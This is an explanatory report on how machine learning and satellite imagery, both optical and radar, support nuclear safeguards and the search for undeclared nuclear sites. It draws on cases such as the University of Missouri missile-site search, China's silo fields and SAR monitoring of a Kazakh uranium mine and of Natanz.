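# Machine learning in nuclear nonproliferation and geospatial intelligence: uses, reliability and risks

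## What nuclear monitors look for and how machine learning fits in

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the nine states that now have them. Its main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Intelligence services also monitor nuclear activity, largely through geospatial intelligence, which is drawn from images and other data tied to places on the Earth. Both inspectors and intelligence analysts have begun to use machine learning, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They usually use it to sort through large numbers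 of images and measurements and pick out the few that a person should examine.

### What safeguards check

Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into weapons. A state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for NPT members without nuclear weapons, and declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. They take samples and read operating records, and they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone touched the material between visits. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to a video the agency showed in November 2026, cited in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium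 opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspectors also work to a timetable. The agency aims to notice within a month if a state diverts one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The IAEA (2026) repeated that goal in a report on Iran, where inspectors have lacked access to the bombed facilities since June 2025.

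These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but they are much less able to show whether it is complete, because a missing item may be somewhere inspectors have no reason to visit. This weakness became clear in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War uncovered a large secret nuclear programme that safeguards had mostly missed. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, cite undeclared sites and equipment bought abroad as the loopholes it exposed. North Korea's conduct in the early 1990s raised similar doubts about whether inspectors could tell a full declaration from a partial one.

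The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States choose whether to sign one. A state that does so tells the agency about its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors also gain access to more places, some at short notice.

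The agency's annual findings reflect this difference. Where a state has a protocol in force and the evaluation is finished, the IAEA can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Elsewhere it concludes only that the *declared* material did. According to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report on the agency's yearly statement, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, and 138 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It reached the broader conclusion for 75 of these, or about four in ten of all 190 states. It reached the narrower one for the other 63, where it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed, and for 32 states that had no protocol.

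Inspectors cannot search a whole country on foot, so they also use other kinds of evidence to judge whether a state's declaration is complete. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists three sources that the IAEA combines: the state's reports, the agency's own inspections and instruments, and other relevant information, including scientific papers, trade databases, news and commercial satellite images. Analysts use the images to check the layout of declared sites, plan inspections, see whether a plant is operating, and look for undeclared mines or construction. Some past investigations of undeclared activity began with information from third parties, which the agency then had to verify.

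### What the fuel cycle looks like from outside

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes industrial plant. The main steps leave different traces:

| Step | What happens there | What an outside observer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Workers dig out ore and extract the uranium | Pits or shaft heads, waste heaps, ponds of processing residue |
| Enrichment | Machines raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 | Large halls, a substantial power supply, a guarded perimeter |
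| Reactor operation | Uranium fissions, giving off heat and forming plutonium | Cooling towers or water intakes, vapour plumes, warm discharges |
| Reprocessing | Chemical plant separates plutonium from used fuel | Heavily built process buildings, a tall stack, characteristic gases |

Some of these traces indicate how busy a site is as well as what it is. Parada and colleagues note that vapour plumes over a cooling tower, or discharges into nearby water, can help analysts estimate how much nuclear material a facility is using or producing.

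Most of these traces are ambiguous on their own. Coal-fired power stations also have cooling towers, and a centrifuge hall can look much like a warehouse from above. Analysts therefore reason from combinations of features and from what they already know about a place. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, which uses China's CFR-600 reactor site as its worked example, puts "establishing context" before collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. Machine learning has so far contributed most to analysing the images and much less to establishing context.

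Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble weapons in small laboratories or at scattered facilities, without the detectable emissions or large infrastructure that enrichment and reprocessing involve. Monitors have therefore long concentrated on the production of fissile material, which they treat as both the bottleneck and the warning sign. Better algorithms do not remove this limit, because a model cannot learn to detect an activity that leaves no trace in the data.

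### The sensors

What a satellite can contribute depends largely on its resolution and revisit time. Resolution is the size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. A hall 50 metres long spans a hundred pixels at half-metre resolution and five at ten-metre resolution. Revisit time is the interval between one chance to image a place and the next, so trucks that arrive and leave within that interval appear in neither image. Commercial satellites in low orbit now supply high-resolution images daily, according to Allison and Herzog, although a pass may not produce a usable image.

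Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, which makes their images the easiest for people to read but useless at night or under cloud. Clouds cover more than half of the globe at any given time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards, security in information age requires integrated approach*. The laboratory's researchers built a model that marks cloud pixel by pixel, so analysts can keep the clear parts of images they would once have discarded whole for exceeding a limit on cloud cover.

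Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image the ground in darkness and through cloud because it supplies its own illumination in the form of radio pulses. The satellite records the echoes as it moves, and a computer combines echoes from many points along its track into one image, as sharp as a much longer antenna would produce. Radar images look little like photographs, however. Metal structures and corners appear bright, smooth surfaces appear dark, and tall objects seem to lean towards the satellite, so a model trained on photographs cannot simply be applied to radar images.

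Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that a surface gives off, usually in less detail than an optical camera. They can help show whether a reactor is running. Allison and Herzog report early promise in combining thermal images with AI, but caution that automatic detection remains difficult because states deliberately mask the signs of nuclear activity. The IAEA is still building its skills with these newer sources. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities for which the agency needs outside support, including the ability to process SAR data and to analyse thermal and other specialised satellite data.

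Closer to the material, the agency relies on cameras. According to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, these run around the clock so that inspectors can confirm that nobody had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility. Most locations have several camera systems, and inspectors have to review the footage from all of them.

Radiation detectors count the gamma rays or neutrons that nuclear material emits. Many also measure the energy of each gamma ray. A plot of counts against energy, called a spectrum, has peaks at energies characteristic of particular isotopes. A classifier can learn to recognise these patterns much as it would shapes in an image.

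Seismic stations monitor for underground nuclear tests. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which is separate from the IAEA, collects their data, along with data on low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans and traces of radioactive substances. The commission uses machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes, according to Allison and Herzog.

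### How a model learns, and what its score means

Two kinds of model, classifiers and detectors, do most of the sorting of monitoring data. A classifier assigns a whole input, such as an image or a spectrum, to a category. A detector finds and labels objects within an image.

To train a classifier for cooling towers, people gather thousands of small image tiles and label each one "tower" or "no tower". The classifier is a long calculation containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values, so its first answers are useless. The training program feeds in some tiles, compares the answers with the labels, calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts it slightly. It goes through the collection repeatedly until the error stops falling. The developers then test the model on labelled tiles they kept out of training, because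 a model can score well on familiar tiles by memorising them.

A detector learns in the same way, but its labels take more work to make because someone has to draw a box around every object of interest. The model learns to produce its own boxes, each with a category and a score. Developers usually count a box as correct if it overlaps the human's box by more than an agreed fraction.

Satellite images are hard to label. Vandy Tombs, a mathematician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of Maxar images that cover 16 by 16 kilometres, in which a car takes up one or two pixels. (That implies pixels a few metres wide; the sharpest commercial images are finer, but a car is still small in them.) Neither people nor algorithms can label objects this small consistently. Parada and colleagues mention further difficulties with nuclear subjects: secrecy, the small number of historical examples,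 and the variety of routes that a state might take to a bomb. So although satellite images are plentiful, very few labelled ones show clandestine enrichment plants.

Transfer learning is a partial solution to the shortage of labelled examples. Developers first train a model on a large collection of related images, so that it learns to recognise edges, roofs, roads and shadows, and then continue training it on the small collection for their task. This can sharply reduce the number of labelled examples they need, but developers still won't know whether their few examples resemble the next secret site.

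Once trained, the model gives each input a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent probability only if the developers have checked that about nine in ten of the inputs scoring 0.9 are what the model labels them. Someone must also choose a threshold, and analysts see only the tiles that score above it.

Suppose that a classifier examines 1,000 tiles, of which 100 show a cooling tower. With the threshold at some middling value, the results (invented here for illustration) might be:

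| | Tower present | No tower |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the tile** | 80 true positives | 45 false positives |
| **Model passes over the tile** | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real cases: 80 of 125, or 64 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.
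- The base rate is how common real cases are among everything examined: 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged tiles that are real cases, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless tiles that the model flags. Here the model flags only one harmless tile in twenty, but more than a third of the tiles that reach the analyst are harmless. The gap between those two shares widens as real cases become rarer, and secret nuclear plants are very rare.

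Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the developers raise it, the model might flag only 60 of the towers and 9 of the harmless tiles. Precision would rise to 87 per cent and the false-positive rate would fall to 1 per cent, but the model would miss 40 towers instead of 20. The developers cannot work out which setting is better from the model alone. An agency looking for an undeclared site might accept many false alarms to avoid missing it, provided it has the staff to check them.

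### Why agencies want automation

The IAEA is short of staff. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, put the number of its inspectors at "some 800". The number of facilities and other locations where they verify material rose from over 1,300 in 2024 to over 1,400 in 2025, according to the agency's account of 2024 and El Balad's report, while the number of field verifications stayed at about 3,000. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) lists more than 415 power reactors in operation and more than 72 under construction. Madden adds that novel reactor designs place new demands on verification.

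The number of satellite images the IAEA acquires each year has grown faster than the number of facilities. Parada and colleagues count 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, and Xinhua reports more than 2,800 in 2025. The total rose fivefold in eight years, but unevenly: it fell by a third in 2020 and barely changed from 2021 to 2023.

The 2,800 images the agency buys each year come to fewer than eight a day, which a modest team of analysts could examine without automation. The stronger reasons for automation are the size of each scene, the much larger stock of images the agency could consult if it could search them, and the surveillance cameras. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025. If each took only one picture every ten minutes, together they would produce about 200,000 a day, nearly all showing a room in which nothing improper is happening. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei therefore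 present AI as the basis for the next generation of software for reviewing surveillance.

Text poses a similar problem. IAEA analysts search scientific papers for research that does not match what a state has declared, but their searches find only documents that contain the chosen words. Parada and colleagues report that the agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by the part of the fuel cycle they cover.

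The IAEA's tight budget makes it hard to hire more people, which would be the obvious alternative. The agency's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which covers all its work, not just safeguards. The budget is based on "zero nominal growth", meaning no increase even for inflation. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the European Union's comment on the draft budget for 2027, says that a run of such budgets amounts to real cuts and cannot last. Carlson and Tilemann write that the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the annual budget, have increasingly failed to pay on time. They also write that the agency's director general warned in June 2026 that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations.

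In January 2026 the IAEA announced an initiative called SGAi "to identify use cases and deploy AI" in safeguards and to set rules for its responsible use. The wording suggests that the programme is still choosing its applications. Parada and colleagues recommend running models alongside the experts, as a second assessment, and list satellite image processing among the more achievable near-term uses. But the shortage of resources that makes automation attractive also slows its development, because the regular budget pays for inspections and the safeguards department, as the IAEA acknowledges, depends heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new tools.

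## Searching large areas for undeclared sites

An undeclared site is a nuclear facility that a state has not reported to the IAEA as its agreements require. Someone has to find the site before inspectors can visit it. Searching satellite images of a whole region by eye is slow, so in a wide-area search, a model first rules out most of the area and analysts then examine the places that remain.

In one well-documented search, Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri looked for anti-aircraft missile launch sites across about 88,600 square kilometres of southeastern China, roughly the area of Jordan (*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, 2017). These sites are rare and the team trained its model on fewer than 100 of them, so the search faced some of the same difficulties as a search for nuclear plants.

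Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has worked on a plan to use machine learning to find reactors, fuel factories and enrichment plants. The work was unfinished when Elliott, Shields and Trevino (2022) described it in *A Review on the State of the Art of Machine Learning*. They add that the IAEA's annual plans for individual states had not emphasised detecting undeclared facilities.

### Choosing what to look for

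A search starts with a signature, which is a visible feature or arrangement of features that distinguishes the target from its surroundings. An anti-aircraft missile site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, with roads linking them. The Missouri team relied on this layout because crews often move the missiles to other sites or store them in buildings. Colour mattered little to the team's three deepest networks, whose accuracy fell by about half a percentage point when tested on black-and-white images.

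Some nuclear facilities are easier to recognize than others, and the most distinctive are not always the most important. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eyes on U* (2019) argues that analysts have neglected uranium mining and milling, which can offer clues about a country's production of fissile material. Mining leaves large traces that are hard to hide, so it suits a search over a wide area. An undeclared enrichment plant would be a more alarming find, but it is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

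The searchers must also choose a resolution. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* explains that the sharper an image is, the less area it covers. Halving the width of a pixel also quadruples the number of pixels to process for the same area. The Missouri team used one-metre pixels, which show a ring of launch pads clearly but a vehicle as only a few pixels. A search can begin with coarser images and use sharper ones only where the first pass finds something.

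### Collecting labelled examples

The Missouri team began with a public list of missile sites around the world. People checked each location against a satellite image and moved the marker to the centre of the site, and more experienced reviewers then checked their work. The checked list contained 2,570 valid sites, of which 2,209 were compact enough to fit in the small images that the networks accept.

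For the search, the team used only 94 of them. All were in China but outside the search region, so the model could not succeed by memorising the sites it was supposed to find. For each site, the team also took four examples of harmless ground, from points five kilometres to the north, south, east and west. These showed similar landscapes without missile sites. If these examples had all come from open desert, the model might have learned to recognise farmland instead of launch pads.

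To make more images from 94 examples, the team mirrored each image, rotated it in five-degree steps, shifted it and made black-and-white copies. This produced 9,504 versions of each site, or nearly 900,000 images in total. The copies help a model recognize a site regardless of its orientation or position, but they do not add any new kinds of site.

The small Chinese collection nevertheless gave better results than the worldwide one. The best network reached an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent on Chinese test images, compared with about 96.5 per cent for a network trained and tested on the worldwide set. Marcum and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity among Chinese sites. Someone looking for a secret nuclear plant cannot rely on such similarity, because the plant may look unlike anything the state has built before.

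The Idaho team gathered coordinates for all 330 reactor sites it could identify. It could not collect images for 19 of them because clouds blocked the view, satellite coverage had gaps, or the reactor shared an image with another site. The number of reactors in existence limits how many examples a team can collect.

### Running a model over the region

There are three main ways to analyse the images, and they need different labels:

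| Method | What the model produces | What people must label | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scene classification | One score for each image | Each image, as target or no target | Sites with a recognisable overall layout |
| Object detection | A box and a score for each object | A box around every object | Distinct objects, such as cooling towers |
| Building segmentation | A category for every pixel | The outline of every building | Measuring and comparing buildings, whatever their purpose |

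The Missouri search used whole-scene classification, which suits a ring of pads that fills the image. The Idaho plan combines a scene classifier with an object detector. In a preliminary test before tuning, the classifier averaged 86 per cent accuracy. At that level it could help to sort a short list of places, but would make far too many mistakes to search a country by itself.

Elliott and colleagues also used a technique called LIME to check what each classification was based on. LIME divides an image into patches and estimates how much each patch raised or lowered the score. An analyst can then see whether the model relied on the reactor buildings or on something incidental, such as the river beside them.

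These networks accept only small images, so searchers have to divide the region into pieces. The Missouri team downloaded about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 metres across. Software then moved a 256-metre window over every tile in steps of 64 metres. The windows overlapped so that a site cut in two by the edge of one window would appear whole in another. The computers classified the resulting 19.7 million windows in about 13 hours.

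The team set the threshold at a score of 0.99 because a lower one would have produced too many false alarms. In tests at this setting, the classifier flagged 94.5 per cent of missile sites and 1.6 per cent of harmless images. Across the region it flagged only 9,278 windows, whereas a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent would have produced more than 300,000 false alarms. The rate was probably lower in the region because the harmless test images all came from land near missile sites, while the region contained much ground that looked nothing like a missile site. The test was also small, with only 376 harmless images before copying.

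### Merging, ranking and reviewing the hits

Because the windows overlap, a single site can produce many flags. The Missouri software grouped nearby flags, added up their scores with more weight on near neighbours, and ranked the clusters. It discarded isolated flags as probable errors. This left 2,079 candidates covering about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15 per cent of the region.

Reviewers then went through the candidates on a web page that showed each one in close-up and in its wider surroundings. They pressed one key to accept a candidate or another to reject it. A third key let them go back, because people who review images quickly tend to repeat a keystroke by mistake.

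A search for undeclared facilities must also compare each detection with the known sites. In the Idaho plan, the software measures the distance between a detected reactor and the nearest known one. If the reactor does not match any on the list, the software runs further models to look for fuel factories or enrichment plants that might serve it. Analysts would still have to establish that the site is a reactor and that the state had failed to declare it.

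### What the missile-site search achieved

To measure the benefit, Marcum and colleagues also had people search the region without the model. The team eventually confirmed 16 missile sites there, including two that were missing from the public list. The searchers performed as follows:

| Searchers | Average time | Sites found, out of 16 | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
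| Three students with image experience, by eye | 60 hours | 12 to 15 | 85% | 95% |
| Four novices, with the ranked candidates | 42 minutes | 11 to 15 | 86% | 95% |
| Two experienced analysts, with the ranked candidates | 43 minutes | 15 each | 94% | 100% |

The novices matched the more experienced students and worked 81 times faster, after an adjustment for the slightly smaller area the model covered. That figure includes only the time people spent searching. Preparing the training images and training the network took about 23 hours of computer time, classification took another 13 hours, and people had already spent time checking the labels. This extra time matters less if an agency repeats the search or extends it to more territory.

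The model also helped people find two sites that nobody had listed. Five of the six people who used it found both. One site had its pads in a half-ring, unlike any other Chinese site in the team's collection, so the classifier handled at least some variation in design.

However, all six missed one site that the three people searching by eye had found. The classifier had given it a score of 0.99999 but had flagged no neighbouring window, so the software treated it as an isolated error and removed it from the list before the reviewers saw it.

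Three years later, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) described a new search of the same region, intended to reduce false alarms. A newer network cut the list from about 2,100 candidates to 354. The team then ran separate models on half-metre-resolution images around each candidate to detect launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles. Combining the models' results cut the error rate by more than 85 per cent and kept all 16 sites. This is a strong result, but 16 sites is a small sample. A system that misses one site in six on average would still find all 16 in about one test in twenty.

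Such reductions matter because a detector that scores well on test images can still make an unmanageable number of mistakes. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy, scanning images of half-metre resolution in small windows, would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. Nearly all of them would be false alarms because real targets are so rare. Analysts who have to check them may tire and stop trusting the system.

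The review would also be slower for nuclear sites. The Missouri novices spent little more than a second on each candidate, long enough to recognise a ring of launch pads but not to tell an enrichment hall from a warehouse. If each candidate took ten minutes, the original list of 2,079 would take nearly 350 hours. A nuclear search would therefore need a much shorter list, or further evidence, such as trade records, to decide which candidates to examine first.

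### Outlining buildings at nuclear sites

Another approach is to have a model outline all the buildings and leave analysts to work out what they are for. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, using a type of network called an Attention U-Net. The network first shrinks an image in stages, so it can combine information from a wide area and recognise that a patch belongs to a building. It then enlarges the result to full size, using detail saved from the earlier stages to place the edges. The "attention" part gives less weight to saved detail from irrelevant background.

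Han and colleagues used a public image dataset and one they made from satellite images of well-known nuclear complexes. They adjusted settings such as the number of images the network processes before it updates its weights, then tried the model on images of nuclear facilities from various sources.

A model that detects buildings can be scored in two ways. A pixel-based test measures how many pixels the model labels correctly, while an object-based test measures how many whole buildings it finds. The results can differ greatly. If a site has one hall of 5,000 square metres and ten sheds of 100 square metres each, a model that outlines the hall perfectly but misses every shed would find 83 per cent of the building area but only one of the eleven buildings.

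The model extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false positives, and Han and colleagues expect it to reduce analysts' workload substantially. The model is useful for mapping a complex that analysts already suspect. The results are weaker evidence that it can find an unknown site, because the tests used images of nuclear facilities rather than of a whole region where such facilities are rare. Analysts also cannot tell from a building's outline what happens inside it.

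An advantage of segmentation is that developers can train models on ordinary buildings, which are plentiful. *Change detection using deep learning based semantic segmentation*, another study of nuclear monitoring, used general datasets of buildings, roads and small objects in images from South Korea's KOMPSAT-3 and 3A satellites. But developers have mostly designed general building models for cities, and *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* notes that these models are harder to apply to fuel-cycle facilities because of the variety of building sizes and types there.

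Small objects are also a problem because they are rare in the training data, according to *Comparison of Semantic Segmentation Performance of U-Net* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022). If vehicles take up one pixel in a thousand, a model can label 99.9 per cent of pixels correctly without finding a vehicle.

### Making up for the shortage of examples

Developers can sometimes train a model on a more common object that tends to accompany the target. Cooling towers are a natural choice for reactors because many coal-fired power stations also have them. But a search for towers will find those power stations too, and will miss reactors without towers. The building in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007, which the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, had no cooling tower and would have drawn its water from the Euphrates.

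Searching for several parts of a site is more robust than searching for one. Cannaday and colleagues had only 101 missile sites for training, but they got 3,910 images of empty launch pads and 2,733 of launch vehicles from them. A nuclear equivalent might combine models for reactor domes, turbine halls, electrical switchyards and water intakes, all of which are more common than secret reactors. Analysts would still have to decide which combinations are suspicious.

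Developers can also create artificial images. The Idaho team used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two models trained against each other. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic images. The team chose a version designed to keep details attached to the surfaces of objects instead of to fixed positions in the image. The team's 86 per cent accuracy figure predates its use of synthetic images, so the figure doesn't show whether they helped. A generator trained on known reactors is likely to produce variations on them, and a secret plant might have a different design.

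Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory, have worked on the same problem. Zoe Gastelum and her colleagues presented a paper on synthetic images for real-world object detection in 2020, a large "hybrid" image dataset in 2021, and *But it Looks so Real! Challenges in Training Models with Synthetic Data for International Safeguards* in 2022. As the last title suggests, images that convince a person may not be good training material. A model can learn to rely on regularities that people overlook, such as textures that repeat too exactly or shadows that are too clean, and then fail on real photographs. Developers can detect this only by testing on real images, which they lack.

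Transfer learning also helps. The Missouri networks had already learned from 1.2 million ordinary photographs before the team trained them on missile sites. Developers can now use unlabelled satellite images for this first stage instead, by hiding parts of each image and training a model to fill them in. The images must still be sharp enough. In many free satellite images, each pixel covers ten metres, so a missile site 250 metres wide is only 25 pixels across.

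Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, might let an analyst describe a target in words instead of collecting example images, but in late 2025 they were unreliable on satellite images. *Satellites are speaking a visual language that today’s AI doesn’t quite get* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports that the models guessed when asked to count damaged buildings, tell ships apart or identify what had changed in a week. A search for nuclear sites depends on the same skills, though newer models may do better. Further training on images of a particular kind of site could help, but developers would then need labelled examples again.

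### How people found China's missile silos

In 2021 researchers discovered 320 new nuclear missile silos in China by recognising a signature themselves. According to Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, the search began with a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen, his colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, matched features in the video to commercial satellite images and located a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where inflatable domes covered new types of silo under construction.

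The domes looked like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. They protected the silos from desert weather and hid them from satellites, but they also gave analysts a distinctive shape to look for. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had used the domes to identify three more silo fields across northern China. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds.

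Korda credits the discovery to the video, the satellite images and the analysts' detective work, and mentions no automated detector. Before Kristensen's find, developers would have had little reason to train a model on inflatable domes. Afterwards, the domes would have made a good target because they looked alike and stood in large groups on open ground, and a model could have checked the rest of the country for more. Examining likely places can reveal new silo fields, but it cannot show that none remain elsewhere. A systematic search with a model could provide some evidence that none remain, if its developers knew how often it missed a field.

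## Watching known sites for change

Analysts who know where a nuclear site is can image the same few square kilometres repeatedly and look for differences. Change detection software compares the images and flags places that differ by more than a chosen amount. The technique has mattered most in Iran, where inspectors have had no access to the bombed nuclear facilities since June 2025.

### Comparing two images

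Two images of a site never match exactly, even if nothing on the ground has changed, so the software begins by aligning them. It finds features that appear in both, such as road junctions, and shifts and stretches one image until those features line up. It also needs a map of ground heights, because a hillside's position in the image changes with the satellite's viewing angle. If the alignment is off by one pixel, a false line appears along the edge of every building.

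The next step is to reduce the effects of season, sunlight and viewing angle. A ten-metre building casts a shadow about 6 metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and about 17 metres long at 30 degrees. If the camera points 20 degrees away from vertical, the roof of a 20-metre building appears about 7 metres to one side of its base. Analysts therefore prefer images from the same season, hour and viewing angle. They can also adjust the brightness of one image until stable surfaces, such as a runway, look the same in both.

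The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other. A second method uses a model to label the pixels in each image, with labels such as building, road or bare soil, and then compares the labels. This method ignores changes that affect only brightness, but it combines the labelling errors from both images. If 90 per cent of the labels in each image are correct and the errors are independent, about 19 per cent of pixels will be mislabelled in at least one image. Developers can also train a network on pairs of images in which people have marked the important changes, but marked examples from nuclear sites are scarce.

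Finally, someone sets a threshold for how large a change must be before the software flags it. A site two kilometres square contains 40,000 ten-metre pixels. If random variation follows a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations (a measure of typical scatter) would flag about 1,800 unchanged pixels in every comparison, and a threshold of three would flag about 110. Software can remove many of these by ignoring isolated pixels, since a new building changes a cluster of them, but a similar rule removed a real missile site from the University of Missouri team's list.

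A correctly flagged change may still have an innocent cause. Defense One (2021) reported on a researcher who used an algorithm from the company Orbital Insight to study North Korea's Pyongsan uranium mine. The algorithm cut the analysis from tens of hours to less than one, but she warned that a change in vegetation does not always mean that a mine has expanded.

### What radar adds

Each pixel in a SAR image holds two measurements. Amplitude is the strength of the echo, and phase is the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. Analysts can look for changes in either.

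In amplitude images, a new wall in open desert appears as a bright patch. But the same kind of event can make the ground brighter in one place and darker in another. *Understanding Landslide Expression in SAR Backscatter Data* (Frauenfelder, 2025) examined more than 1,000 landslides in 30 areas and found both effects, depending on the land cover, the terrain and the material that slid. Snow and the distortion of steep slopes hid some landslides altogether. A model trained to find fresh spoil heaps would probably have the same difficulty, so it would need training examples from varied landscapes and more than one viewing direction.

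Phase can reveal smaller disturbances. The echo from one pixel combines reflections from many stones and clods of earth. If nobody disturbs them, they combine in nearly the same way on the next pass. If a lorry drives over them, the pattern changes, even though the ground may look the same in a photograph. Coherence measures how well the two patterns agree:

coherence = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

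Here s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from one pixel on two dates, written as complex numbers that hold both amplitude and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase, so multiplying the two leaves the phase difference. The software adds the results over a small window of neighbouring pixels. Coherence is close to 1 if the phase difference is the same throughout the window, and falls towards 0 if the differences are random, because the results then largely cancel out. Rain and growing plants also lower coherence, so the method works best on dry, bare ground.

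Where coherence stays high, analysts can also use the phase difference to measure how far the ground has moved, a technique called interferometry. The European Sentinel-1 radar satellites, whose data are free, use a wavelength of about 5.6 centimetres. If the ground rises 7 millimetres towards the satellite, the pulse's round trip shortens by 14 millimetres, a quarter of a wavelength. With a long series of images, analysts can average out much of the interference from the atmosphere and measure movements of a few millimetres.

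### Learning what is normal

To judge whether ten lorries at a gate means a busy day or a quiet one, analysts need a baseline, a record of how the site usually looks and how much it varies. Two images are not enough to build one. Analysts divide the site into zones, such as gates, roads and tunnel entrances, and measure each zone in every available image. If a car park averages 12 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 3, a count of 25 deserves attention. The baseline should also allow for weekends, holidays and the seasons.

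Free radar archives now go back far enough to track changes at known sites over a decade. Tearline's *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* describes how Sentinel-1 images and standard mapping tools were used to automatically count large ships near the North Korean port of Nampo from 2015 to 2025. More frequent data are now coming from a US-Indian radar satellite launched in July 2025, which covers the Earth's land and ice twice every 12 days, according to NASA's *NISAR’s View of Mount Rainier*.

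Analysts still have to trade detail for frequency. *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images*, an imagery analyst's article in E-International Relations, notes that Google Earth Pro offers images with 30- or 50-centimetre pixels but may not update an area for months or years. Sentinel and Landsat satellites return every five to eight days, but their pixels are 10 or 30 metres wide. Many satellites also pass over at the same local time each day, so a baseline built from their images can miss a night shift. If construction continues for years, the software may start to treat it as normal.

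### Radar at a mine, a mountain and a reactor site

*Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* (Shin, Fowler and Pasquali, 2022) reports tests of these methods at three kinds of site, done for Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the One Earth Future foundation.

The team's clearest result came from West Mynkuduk, a uranium mine in Kazakhstan. Its operators dissolve the uranium underground and pump the solution to the surface, so there is no pit or heap of waste rock to photograph. An optical image showed vehicle tracks and some processing buildings but not where extraction was taking place. The team calculated coherence across 43 Sentinel-1 images taken over about a year, then mapped each spot's average coherence and how much it varied relative to that average. Ground that people were disturbing stood out because its coherence varied more. Interferometry then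 narrowed the search to areas where the surface was moving. Shin's *Leveraging SAR for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* later showed that the movement at two possible extraction points clearly sped up from early 2022. The team presumed that these were the active parts of the mine but did not report checking this against the operator's records.

The enrichment case was a mountain near Iran's Natanz complex, where Iran had been digging since late 2020. Shin and colleagues do not name it, but the description matches Pickaxe Mountain. They used nearly 400 images from 2014 to 2022, about half from southbound passes and half from northbound ones. The surface above the tunnel entrances began to move faster in late 2020 and early 2021, about when the digging started. Analysts already knew about the excavation, so the result does not show that they could have discovered it this way. The measurements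 also could not determine whether Iran was building an enrichment plant or a workshop for assembling centrifuges.

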